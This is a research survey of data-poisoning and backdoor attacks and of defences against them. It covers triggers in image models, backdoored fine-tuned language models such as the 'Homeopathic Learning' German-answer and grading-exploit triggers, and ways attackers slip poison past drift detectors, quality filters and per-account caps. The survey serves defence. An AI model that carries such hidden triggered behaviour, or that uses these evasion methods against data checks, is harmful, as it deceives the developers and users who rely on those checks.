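*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that these failures have a common cause. A trigger is a pattern that makes a particular class more likely, and so is any useful feature of honest data. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing any labels. The trained model tended to classify other things in hats as cats. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and nothing in the dataset shows whether an attacker planted them.

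Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier research found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found similar triggers in unpoisoned models. In that study, activation clustering gave overlapping scores to sets of images with and without these triggers.

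A detector therefore has to assume something about the attack or about the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind the main types of defence:

| Defence | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Poisoned and clean examples have clearly different learned features | The attacker makes the features overlap |
| Searches for a trigger of a given size or shape | The trigger is small or has a known form | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
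| Inverse self-paced learning | Training on poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Certified voting among several models | The features that the model needs are more common than the poison | Good accuracy depends on rare features |

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature as s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is the model's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, when k of the training examples have it. A feature is strong if adding one more such example raises this score a lot. A natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so the defender would have no reason to ignore it. Looking for the strongest feature is therefore sensible, but finding it doesn't show that an attacker put it there, because a clean dataset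 also has a strongest feature.

The researchers compared the methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy after removal and retraining, measured on photographs containing the trigger. A figure of about 85 means the backdoor no longer works.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
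| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 20 | 20 | 20 | 31 | 86 | 85 |
| Wrong labels, 5% poison | 13 | 13 | not reported | 14 | 86 | 83 |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | 42 | 51 | 51 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% poison | 52 | 57 | 52 | 72 | 71 | 85 |

Spectral signatures did much worse against wrong labels here than in 2018. The amount of poison may be part of the reason. These percentages refer to the whole dataset, so 5% is 2,500 photographs. If they come from all ten classes, they make up about a third of the target class and are no longer a small minority. That doesn't explain the poor result at 1.5%, where poison would make up only about 13% of the class. In another attack with 1.5% poison, the same method raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, so the trigger seems to matter too.

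The strongest-feature method was the only one to reach at least 83% in every test. It also took a great deal of computation, because the researchers estimated feature strength by training 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random part of the data. Its assumption failed once, with wrong labels and 5% poison. A random half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned photographs that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%, but a defender who didn't know which photographs were poisoned would have had more trouble noticing the problem. Self-paced learning did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in six of the eight tests and fell far behind in only one, so it may be the more practical choice.

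### Anomaly detectors on fine-tuning text

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether an outlier detector could find malicious examples among questions and answers that volunteers contribute for fine-tuning language models. They used a set of mathematics problems with 5,040 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones (about 2%). The poisoned examples were meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' questions.

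They tried three anomaly detectors for text. CVDD learns what typical passages have in common, DATE trains a model on artificial tasks made from the text, and SIK looks for isolated points among numerical summaries of the passages. They ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. They also had an AI judge rate each question-answer pair for relevance, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards.

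| Check | Part examined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | question | 0% | 0% |
| CVDD | answer | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| CVDD | both | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| DATE | question | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| DATE | answer | 0% | 0% |
| DATE | both | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | question | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | answer | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK | both | 0% | 0% |
| AI judge | both | 1.7% | 4.1% |

Recall is the detection rate. Five of the ten configurations found no poison. Since about 2% of the examples were poisoned, picking examples at random would give a precision of about 2%, so DATE on questions, SIK on answers and the AI judge did no better than chance. The judge flagged about 58 clean examples for each poisoned one. Only CVDD did clearly better than chance, and even its best configuration missed about 60% of the poison.

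The researchers set the detectors' cutoffs to flag about 2% of the examples, which was the true share of poison. This gave the detectors an advantage, because a real defender would not know that share. The poisoned examples were fluent, relevant and looked harmless, so they contained little that a detector of strange text or a judge of quality could flag.

The four text checks are a weaker test of learned features than the image experiments, because none of them used features from the model being fine-tuned. Tran and colleagues took features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, and that training rewarded responding to the trigger. The text results show that general anomaly detectors are a poor defence against this attack, but they don't show how well spectral signatures or activation clustering would have done.

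### Comparing pictures with their captions

Image-text data gives a defender more to compare. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a small amount of poison can change a model only if many poisoned examples push it in the same direction. The poisoned pairs must therefore share some pattern, even though each may look normal on its own.

TraceGuard uses public image and text models to look for such patterns before the developer trains anything. For each picture, it finds the ten most similar pictures and checks whether their captions are also similar. It then does the same in reverse, starting from the caption. It also looks for repeated phrases, and for phrases whose removal makes a caption fit better with the captions of similar pictures. It combines six such measurements into five rankings, and examples in the top 10% of several rankings become the initial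 suspects. The program then refines this group using phrases the suspects share, and determines how many examples to remove without a prior estimate of the amount of poison.

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. VDC, the best of the other filters, removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. It uses an AI model to judge whether picture and text match. After retraining on the filtered data, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations.

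That is far better than the text detectors did, but a high detection rate did not always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as with no defence. The missed 9% was enough to keep the attack working, since removing every poisoned example in a follow-up test reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard in harder conditions. In one attack, it missed the poison at every tested share below 5%. This is a serious weakness because real attackers may control much less than that. On datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples, or 20% when the data came from mixed sources. An attacker who knew the method could reduce its detection rate to 1% in one case, but only by weakening the attack so much that it rarely worked. But a similar change to another attack reduced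 detection to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. TraceGuard therefore seems most useful for choosing which data to investigate, especially when a developer already suspects substantial poisoning.

### Quality scores are not safety checks

Many developers already filter their data with models that score its quality, and this might remove poison as a side effect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested the idea by mixing 100 bad examples with 1,900 ordinary instructions and removing those with the lowest scores. They compared openly harmful examples with two sets of harmless-looking ones, which earlier researchers had selected because training on them weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how many of the 100 remained in the tests with Llama 2:

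| Share of data removed | Openly harmful | Harmless-looking, set 1 | Harmless-looking, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 95 | 98 |
| 30% | 6 | 88 | 83 |
| 90% | 0 | 32 | 39 |

Filtering by quality score removed most of the openly harmful material, which tended to be badly written. It worked much less well on the harmless-looking examples, whose scores overlapped with those of ordinary data. Removing 90% of the data still left about a third of these examples, and they made up a larger share of the remaining data than of the original.

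Training on the harmless-looking examples alone raised Llama 2's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.13 to between 3.08 and 3.46. Training on the unfiltered mixture produced scores of only 2.35 and 2.51, and most of that increase came from the ordinary instructions, which produced a score of 2.25 on their own. Examples that the attacker had optimized for both quality and harm were more dangerous. More than 90% of them remained after the strictest filtering, and the three models tested scored between 3.30 and 4.01. A developer should therefore test the safety of the finished model separately, whatever the quality scores of its data.

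### When clean data makes poison stronger

Ordinary data diluted the poison in that experiment, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which clean data had the opposite effect. The researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

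The same thing happened in three other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Unwanted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | answers in a 19th-century style | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that exploit the grading of a task | harmful answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Marked digits labelled 7 | other marked digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

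These rates are for inputs that contain the trigger. The second case is the most worrying for safety, though the effect was smaller. Its trigger was an instruction that openly asked the model to exploit the grading. Developers sometimes add such instructions during training so that the model won't exploit the grading without them.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) always appears together with the trigger (the name Michael), so training can't tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. It mostly attributes the behaviour to the task, which has no effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the trigger. The share of the behaviour that the model picks up is:

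L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and c how hard it is to link it to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

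The experiments broadly agree with this. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero, and so did removing the names from every example. However, one of the language models learned the behaviour from poison alone when there were 50,000 or more poisoned examples, which the theoretical model doesn't explain. The researchers fine-tuned only two small language models, mostly by training a small set of added parameters, so the effect may be weaker or absent in large models or in pretraining. Earlier studies of other attacks found that clean data made little difference or weakened the poison.

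Even so, the result exposes a weakness in any method that checks examples or batches in isolation. A developer might fine-tune a test model on a new supplier's batch, see no change in behaviour and accept it. In the German experiment, that test would have passed a batch that became harmful when combined with the developer's own clean data. Reading the examples one by one would not have helped either, because they contained only lists of numbers. It is safer to test a model trained on the full mixture, or at least on the new batch together with existing data for the same task.

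Testing the mixture still requires prompts that set off the backdoor, and the defender usually doesn't know the trigger. A near match may be enough to raise suspicion. In the experiment on exploiting the grading, an instruction that resembled the trigger produced harmful answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the original model. A developer could also remove features that occur in only one source, such as its templates or tags, before combining the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it as a defence. It would work only if the trigger were among the features removed.

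## Google's data validation system: testing each day's data for skew

A skew test can reveal a change in a batch of data even when every example in it looks ordinary. Microsoft's 2019 guide advises running such tests daily, and Google built a system that does this on the data for its own products. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams were using the system to check several petabytes of data a day. Google released it in 2018 as a free library, TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), for developers whose data are too large to inspect by hand and often arrive continuously (Mewald and Polyzotis, 2018, *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation*).

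Google designed the system to catch accidental errors rather than attacks. It is still worth studying as a defence because many developers already run similar checks and may assume that these would also reveal poisoning.

### Schemas, skew and drift

The simplest check compares the data with a schema, a description of what each feature, or column, should contain. A schema can require a feature to be a number, appear in every example, or take only certain values. TFDV drafts the schema from existing data, and developers should review and correct the draft, according to TensorFlow's documentation.

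TFDV also compares training data with serving data, the data the model receives in use. A large difference between them is called training-serving skew. A third check, for drift, compares each span of data with the next, such as Monday's training data with Tuesday's. For the skew and drift checks, the developer sets a threshold for each feature, and TFDV raises an alert when the distance between the two distributions exceeds it. According to TensorFlow, choosing the threshold takes domain knowledge and repeated experiments.

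Most of the errors that teams at Google found this way were bugs. One team used machine learning to decide when to ask app users for feedback. The values of one text feature were in mixed case in the training data but in lower case in the serving data, so the model kept receiving values it hadn't been trained on. Converting the training data to lower case measurably improved the model. Another team, moving to a new platform, got an alert that many training examples lacked some features, and traced the problem to the program that generated the data.

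Bugs like these usually affect a large share of the examples and aren't designed to stay below a threshold. Label flips pass the schema check because "spam" and "not spam" are both permitted values. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) criticizes most drift detectors for treating drift as unrelated to the model in use, since an attacker chooses changes for their effect on that model.

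### Measuring the change

Suppose that a webmail provider trains its spam filter on 10,000 user reports a day, and that the mix of reported messages changes overnight:

| Type of message | Monday | Tuesday | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 5,000 | 4,700 | −3 points |
| Newsletters | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Personal | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Banks | 500 | 800 | +3 points |

TFDV's measure for categories like these is the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any category's share. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i on the two days, the distance is:

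L∞ = max |pᵢ − qᵢ| = 0.03

For numeric features, TFDV uses an approximate version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure compares each day with the average of the two days, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The first sum is 0.0021 and the second is 0.0018, so the divergence is about 0.0020. Some tools report its square root instead, which is 0.044 here. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, part of the manual for a monitoring library, calls the square root the Jensen–Shannon distance. A threshold chosen for the divergence is badly wrong for the distance, and vice versa.

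The third option is a chi-square test, which asks how likely a difference this large would be if both days' reports came from the same distribution. When both days have the same number of reports, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts, the statistic is:

χ² = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²/(aᵢ + bᵢ) = 9.3 + 69.2 = 78.5

With four categories, chance produces a value above 11.3 only 1% of the time, so the mix has almost certainly changed. Most of the total comes from bank messages, which increased by 60%, while messages from shops fell by only 6%. The L-infinity distance treats the two changes as equal because both are three percentage points, which makes it a weak test for rare categories. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* documents a version that runs inside a database and has a default threshold of 0.3. At that setting, the share of bank messages could rise from 5% to almost 35% without triggering an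 alert.

### Why Google avoided significance tests

The chi-square test looks like the better choice in this example, but it becomes hard to use as the amount of data grows. For small changes, and with n examples on each day, χ² is about 4n times the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The same change in the mix therefore gives a statistic ten times as large when there is ten times as much data:

| Examples per day | Share of bank messages | L∞ | JS | χ² |
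|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% to 8% | 0.03 | 0.0020 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 5% to 8% | 0.03 | 0.0020 | 78.5 |
| 100 million | 5% to 5.02% | 0.0002 | 0.0000001 | 43.9 |

In the last row, the share of bank messages has changed by 0.02 percentage points, which would make no difference to most models, but the test still detects the change. Real data are never exactly the same from one day to the next, so with 100 million examples the test would probably raise an alarm every day.

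Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, in *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning*, gave this as a reason for preferring L-infinity at Google. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* likewise warns that chi-square tests produce false positives and depend on sample size. Breck and colleagues also rejected a related measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, because product teams had trouble understanding its values and choosing a threshold. Anyone on the team can discuss an L-infinity rule such as "no category may move by more than one percentage point".

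However, a larger dataset makes a fixed threshold weaker against attacks that need a certain number of examples rather than a certain share. A threshold of 0.01 lets an attacker flip about 100 labels in a batch of 10,000, but about a million in a batch of 100 million.

False alarms remain a problem with all of these measures. In a case study at a large technology company, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues improved precision by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method (*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, 2023). That could save engineers a lot of time, but the errors were again faults in the data rather than attacks.

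### How many flipped labels a test can detect

Suppose that half of the provider's 10,000 daily reports are normally labeled "not spam". If the reports are independent, chance gives this share a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. An attacker who flips 100 labels from "spam" to "not spam" moves the share by one percentage point, or two standard deviations. Flipping 500 labels moves it by ten standard deviations. In general, f flips among n reports move the share by 2f/√n standard deviations.

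Whether the provider notices depends on where it sets the threshold:

| Alert threshold | False alarms per year | Catches 100 flips | Catches 200 flips | Catches 500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 17 | 50% | 98% | almost always |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 | 16% | 84% | almost always |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.02 | 2% | 50% | almost always |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the provider knows the normal share exactly. If it compares each day's reports with the previous day's, both vary randomly, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.71 points. Real reports are also not independent, since one unpopular newsletter can prompt hundreds of similar reports in an afternoon. If the share normally has a standard deviation of two points, 100 flips shift it by half a standard deviation and 500 flips by 2.5. The provider should therefore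 measure the variation over a few months instead of relying on the formula.

Testing each slice separately can considerably reduce the number of labels an attacker can flip before an alert becomes likely. Suppose the provider divides the reports by sender into 100 slices of 100 reports each, and an attacker flips 20 labels, all on messages from one bank. The overall share moves by only 0.4 standard deviations, but the share in the bank's slice moves by 20 percentage points, or four standard deviations. If the alert threshold is three standard deviations, about 15 flips in one slice have an even chance of triggering an alert, compared with 150 across the whole dataset.

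Running a hundred tests a day at this threshold would raise about 100 false alarms a year instead of one. Raising the threshold to 4.2 standard deviations brings the number back to about one, and the attacker can then flip about 21 labels before facing a 50% chance of detection. Testing each slice therefore seems very worthwhile, but only against an attack on one slice. If the attacker spreads 150 flips evenly over all 100 senders, each slice moves by just 0.3 standard deviations, so the provider still needs the overall test. The provider also can't keep dividing the data, because splitting by sender and by 100 countries at once would leave an average of one report per slice. Even a single account rarely supplies enough reports in a day for this kind of test.

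### When the reference moves

TFDV's drift check compares each span with the one before it, so Tuesday's data are the reference for Wednesday's. If an attacker adds poison gradually, the reference moves with it. Suppose the attacker flips 10 labels on the first day, 20 on the second, and so on. The following table leaves out random variation:

| Day | Labels flipped that day | Change since previous day | Change since day 0 | Cumulative test |
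|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 points | 1.0 points | 6.4 |
| 15 | 150 | 0.1 points | 1.5 points | 16.9 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.1 points | 3.0 points | 78.4 |

The day-to-day change never comes near any reasonable threshold. If the provider keeps day 0 as a fixed reference and sets the threshold at three standard deviations, or 1.5 points, the system raises an alert on day 15, after 1,200 flips. Without an alert, the total would reach 4,650 by day 30.

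The last column shows a cumulative test known as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations in the same direction. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which day t's share exceeds the fixed reference. The score is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 each day keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. A common alert threshold is 5, which the score exceeds here on day 10, after 550 flips.

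Neither remedy works if the normal share really changes. If users gradually start reporting more good mail as "not spam", the provider will eventually get an alert every day, and the cumulative test will only make the alerts start sooner. It makes sense to require a person to approve each new reference after looking at a sample of the reports behind the change, because automatic updates allow slow poisoning.

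### ANTIDOTE and the "Boiling Frog"

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a paper by researchers in Berkeley, studies slow poisoning of a detector that retrains itself every week. The detector looks for denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. It monitors a backbone network, the part of the internet that carries traffic between regions, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which measurements vary most. Let y be the traffic on all the network's links at one moment. The detector splits y into a part that follows the four main patterns of past traffic and a remainder, yₐ. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder, ‖yₐ‖², exceeds a cutoff.

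The simulated attacker planned a flood along a particular route and prepared by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along it during the training week. Because PCA captures only variation, uneven chaff on one route makes large swings there part of the normal pattern. The later flood then leaves a smaller remainder outside that pattern.

A year earlier, the same group's *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes, measured every five minutes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. An attacker who controlled one node and could observe its traffic doubled this rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links, and raised it to 24% by adding 10%. In the slow version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic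 by 5% each week. After three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

As a safeguard, the operator removed any detected anomalies from the data before each weekly retraining. But the detector had itself been trained on the previous week's chaff. In a later paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) compared growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. The two faster rates greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks. The two slower rates took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

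Using more principal components did not help. ANTIDOTE, the defence that worked and gave the 2009 paper its name, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which extreme values can't dominate. The MAD is the median distance from the median. For the measurements 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the MAD is 1. If the 12 becomes 62, the standard deviation rises to 21, but the MAD is still 1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the largest MAD and sets its cutoff using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does.

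With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector did little better than guessing, while ANTIDOTE remained much more accurate on nearly all routes. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well. But like other robust estimates, ANTIDOTE fails if chaff is present more than half the time.

Limiting the attacker's influence is another way to protect a detector that keeps learning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studied a simpler detector that measures distance from the centre of past data. It found that an unconstrained attacker could poison the detector effectively, but that poisoning could become arbitrarily difficult under constraints such as control over only part of the traffic or a limit on the detector's false positive rate.

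### Poison that looks like ordinary drift

The security company F-Secure ran into a related difficulty with data from many computers. Its model learned which programs normally start which others. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever starts the command prompt, so that combination suggests an attack. The model scores each pair roughly as follows:

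score = share of launches with this pair / (parent's share × child's share)

A low score means two common programs rarely appear together. The model sorts scores into categories using thresholds learned from the same data, and higher categories are more suspicious. F-Secure's *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* describes an experiment in which 247 computers reported about 22.5 million launches in a day. The simulated attacker controlled one of the computers and wanted the model to treat a suspicious pair as less unusual.

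One attack used negative counts, which a schema check would reject. Another added rare launches that were unrelated to the suspicious pair but shifted the thresholds. In one test, 9,047 false launches, or 0.04% of the total, moved the pair from category 50 to category 30. The overall distribution of scores barely changed, and F-Secure concluded that ordinary drift could easily explain the differences. In another test, 345,466 false launches, or 1.5% of the total, moved a pair from category 40 to category 10. The overall distribution still would not have raised much suspicion, but the thresholds moved so far that anyone monitoring them during retraining should have noticed. A defender should therefore track the quantities that determine the model's decisions, such as these thresholds, as well as the data as a whole.

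Checking the number of launches each computer reported would have been less reliable. The average was about 91,000, so the smaller attack was well within the normal range. The larger attack was almost four times the average, but one legitimate computer had reported 5.6 million launches.

A follow-up, *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021), described tests of robust estimates on reports from 3,149 computers, one of them poisoned. Discarding the highest 10% of the counts for each pair did not stop the attack, because each targeted pair had reports from at most five honest computers and the poisoned one, and 10% of six reports is less than one. Using the median or discarding the highest 50% did stop it.

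The median would soon have failed against a larger group of compromised computers. If five honest computers report a pair once or twice each and six compromised ones, only 0.2% of all the computers, report it 2,000 times each, the median of the 11 reports is 2,000. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, found that spreading an attack over a few computers defeated almost any robust estimate of this type when honest reports were rare. The robust estimates also made the model much less useful because they discarded the large honest differences between computers. Giving every computer equal weight could also help the attacker by shrinking the large honest contributions.

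Marchal and colleagues got better results by checking each computer's report before combining it with the others. For each of the nine more suspicious categories, they calculated the share of launches in that category and the share due to its most frequent pair. They then trained an outlier detector on these 18 numbers, using only reports they believed to be clean. It outperformed the other defences they tested at stopping the attacks and at preserving the model's accuracy. This is a skew test that treats each computer's report as a slice and compares it with a trusted reference. They recommend having people monitor the detector's alerts where these are not precise enough to act on automatically.

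### Changes that cancel out

A drift detector can also miss a large change because of the way it divides up time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, analysed detectors that compare the average distribution in one window of time with that in another. Any pattern that has the same average in both windows escapes detection, however good the measure of distance is. They worked out exactly which patterns these are, assuming unlimited data and a test after every new example:

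| Reference window | Changes that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Slides along just behind the current window | patterns that repeat once per window length |
| Fixed at the start | repeating patterns with the same average as the reference |
| Grows to include all past data | changes within the initial reference period, if the data then stay constant at its average |

Suppose a provider compares the last seven days of data with the previous seven, and an attacker floods it with false reports every Monday. Once both windows include an attack, their averages match. A daily comparison would reveal the Monday peak but would also raise an alert every weekend.

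Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. The results agreed with the theory in all but one case. The detector with a sliding reference caught the streams that the one with a growing reference missed, and vice versa. In theory, running both leaves no pattern completely undetectable. With limited data, though, noise can still mask a small change, and running two detectors produces more false alarms.

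Tests that check one feature at a time, as TFDV's do, miss changes in the relationships between features. If an attacker relabels 50 bank messages as spam and 50 advertisements as "not spam", the shares of each label and each message type stay the same. Only a test of labels within each type would show the difference, which is another reason to test by slice. A detector that processes one day's data at a time also does not use the time of day when reports arrived, so it would not distinguish 500 reports in one minute from 500 spread over 24 hours.

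A defender can also use these blind spots. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network using data on pipe pressure, which changes when there is a leak. Demand for water also varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. With one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends, but with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak, because the weekly cycle cancelled out. Webmail reports may well have a weekly cycle too, and one-week windows would then reduce false alarms. They would also help an attacker who follows the weekly cycle avoid detection, a risk that doesn't arise when looking for leaks.

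## "Not spam" reports in webmail: limiting what each account contributes

When webmail users find a genuine message in the spam folder, they can press a "not spam" button, and the provider may then train its filter on that message as an example of good mail. Spammers also control accounts, and when they press the button on their own spam, they change its label from spam to good mail.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, called this practice vote gaming and measured it at a large webmail provider. Spammers used bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which kept their sending addresses in use for longer. In four months of votes, the researchers found 1.1 million suspect accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that is a share of all honest accounts, the method would wrongly flag 170,000 of every 100 million. If it is a share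 of the flagged accounts, fewer than 2,000 were wrongly flagged. In either case, the provider can ignore an account's votes without closing the account, which is also fairer to the owners of accounts that really were hijacked.

Gmail had the same problem several years later. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spam groups do this. The account is good evidence that these attacks happen, but it gives no figures for the false reports or their effect on the filter, so it doesn't show how well any particular defence worked.

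Bursztein recommends that the provider prevent a small group of users or addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. The provider should also compare each new filter with the previous one and release it only if it passes a test on a trusted set.

### Capping each account

A skew test on the day's reports might reveal a flood of false ones, but a contributor limit reduces the damage even if nobody notices them.

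Suppose that 500,000 honest users send two reports each, and 200 hostile accounts send 5,000 each. Each group sends 1,000,000 reports, so half of the data is hostile. If the provider counts at most ten reports per account, every honest report still counts, but the hostile accounts contribute only 2,000, or 0.2% of the total.

An attacker can get around the cap by using more accounts. If honest users contribute H reports and the cap is c, the number of accounts needed to supply a share s of the data is:

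N = s × H / [(1 − s) × c]

Regaining half of the data takes 1,000,000/10 = 100,000 accounts. A tenth of the data takes about 11,000.

| Cap per account | Hostile share with 200 accounts | Accounts needed for half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 200 |
| 100 | 2% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 500,000 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 500,000 |

Lowering the cap from two to one doesn't help here, because it halves the honest reports as well as the attacker's. Even the strictest cap can only reduce an attacker's share of the reports to the attacker's share of the accounts.

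The cap has to cover the whole period the training data comes from. If the honest users each send their two reports over a month but the cap is ten per day, a hostile account can contribute 300 reports in 30 days, and about 3,300 such accounts can supply half of the data.

A cap on each account's total votes also gives little protection against an attack on behalf of one spam campaign. If 3,000 honest users report the campaign as spam, 300 hostile accounts with ten votes each can match them. If the provider counts only one vote per account for each campaign, the attacker needs 3,000 accounts. This second limit would hardly affect honest users and seems well worth adding, though the provider would have to recognize which messages belong to the same campaign.

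Instead of a fixed cap, the provider can give each further report from an account less weight. Bursztein suggests this without specifying a formula. One simple rule gives the first report a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on:

| Reports from one account | Total weight, cap of 10 | Total weight, declining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 9.1 |

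The two rules do about equally well against the original 200 accounts, where declining weights leave the attacker with 0.24% of the total. Declining weights do better against an attacker who sends ten reports from each of many accounts. That attacker would need about 256,000 accounts to match the honest weight, compared with 100,000 under the other rule. Sending 5,000 reports from each account would reduce the number needed to about 82,000, but that volume would be easy to notice.

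### Sybil attacks

A per-account limit is only as effective as the provider's ability to stop one person from opening many accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed this problem for peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another without central control. Such a system might keep copies of a file on several computers in case one is hostile. If one hostile computer can pose as several computers, it may end up holding every copy.

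Without a trusted authority, two participants can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, the system could give each a hard puzzle and a short time to solve it. Douceur proved that such tests have severe limits:

- The weakest honest computer has to be able to pass. An attacker with 1,000 times its computing power can therefore pass as 1,000 participants.
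- Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use one computer to pass it again and again under different names.
- Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker who controls five members can admit any number of false ones.

A webmail provider is in a better position because it decides who gets an account, but it usually doesn't know who its users are. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The certifier must give each person exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and must also find and revoke stolen identities. Few people would go through such a check to open a free email account.

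Providers therefore often ask for a phone number and send it a code. A seller of false accounts can use the same number repeatedly, which is the weakness Douceur identified in tests taken at different times. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues studied 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse and found that fewer than 30% of the phone numbers were unique. The people registering these accounts typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with about a month for honest users. A second code sent a few weeks later would probably catch many false accounts, though it would also inconvenience people who had changed their number.

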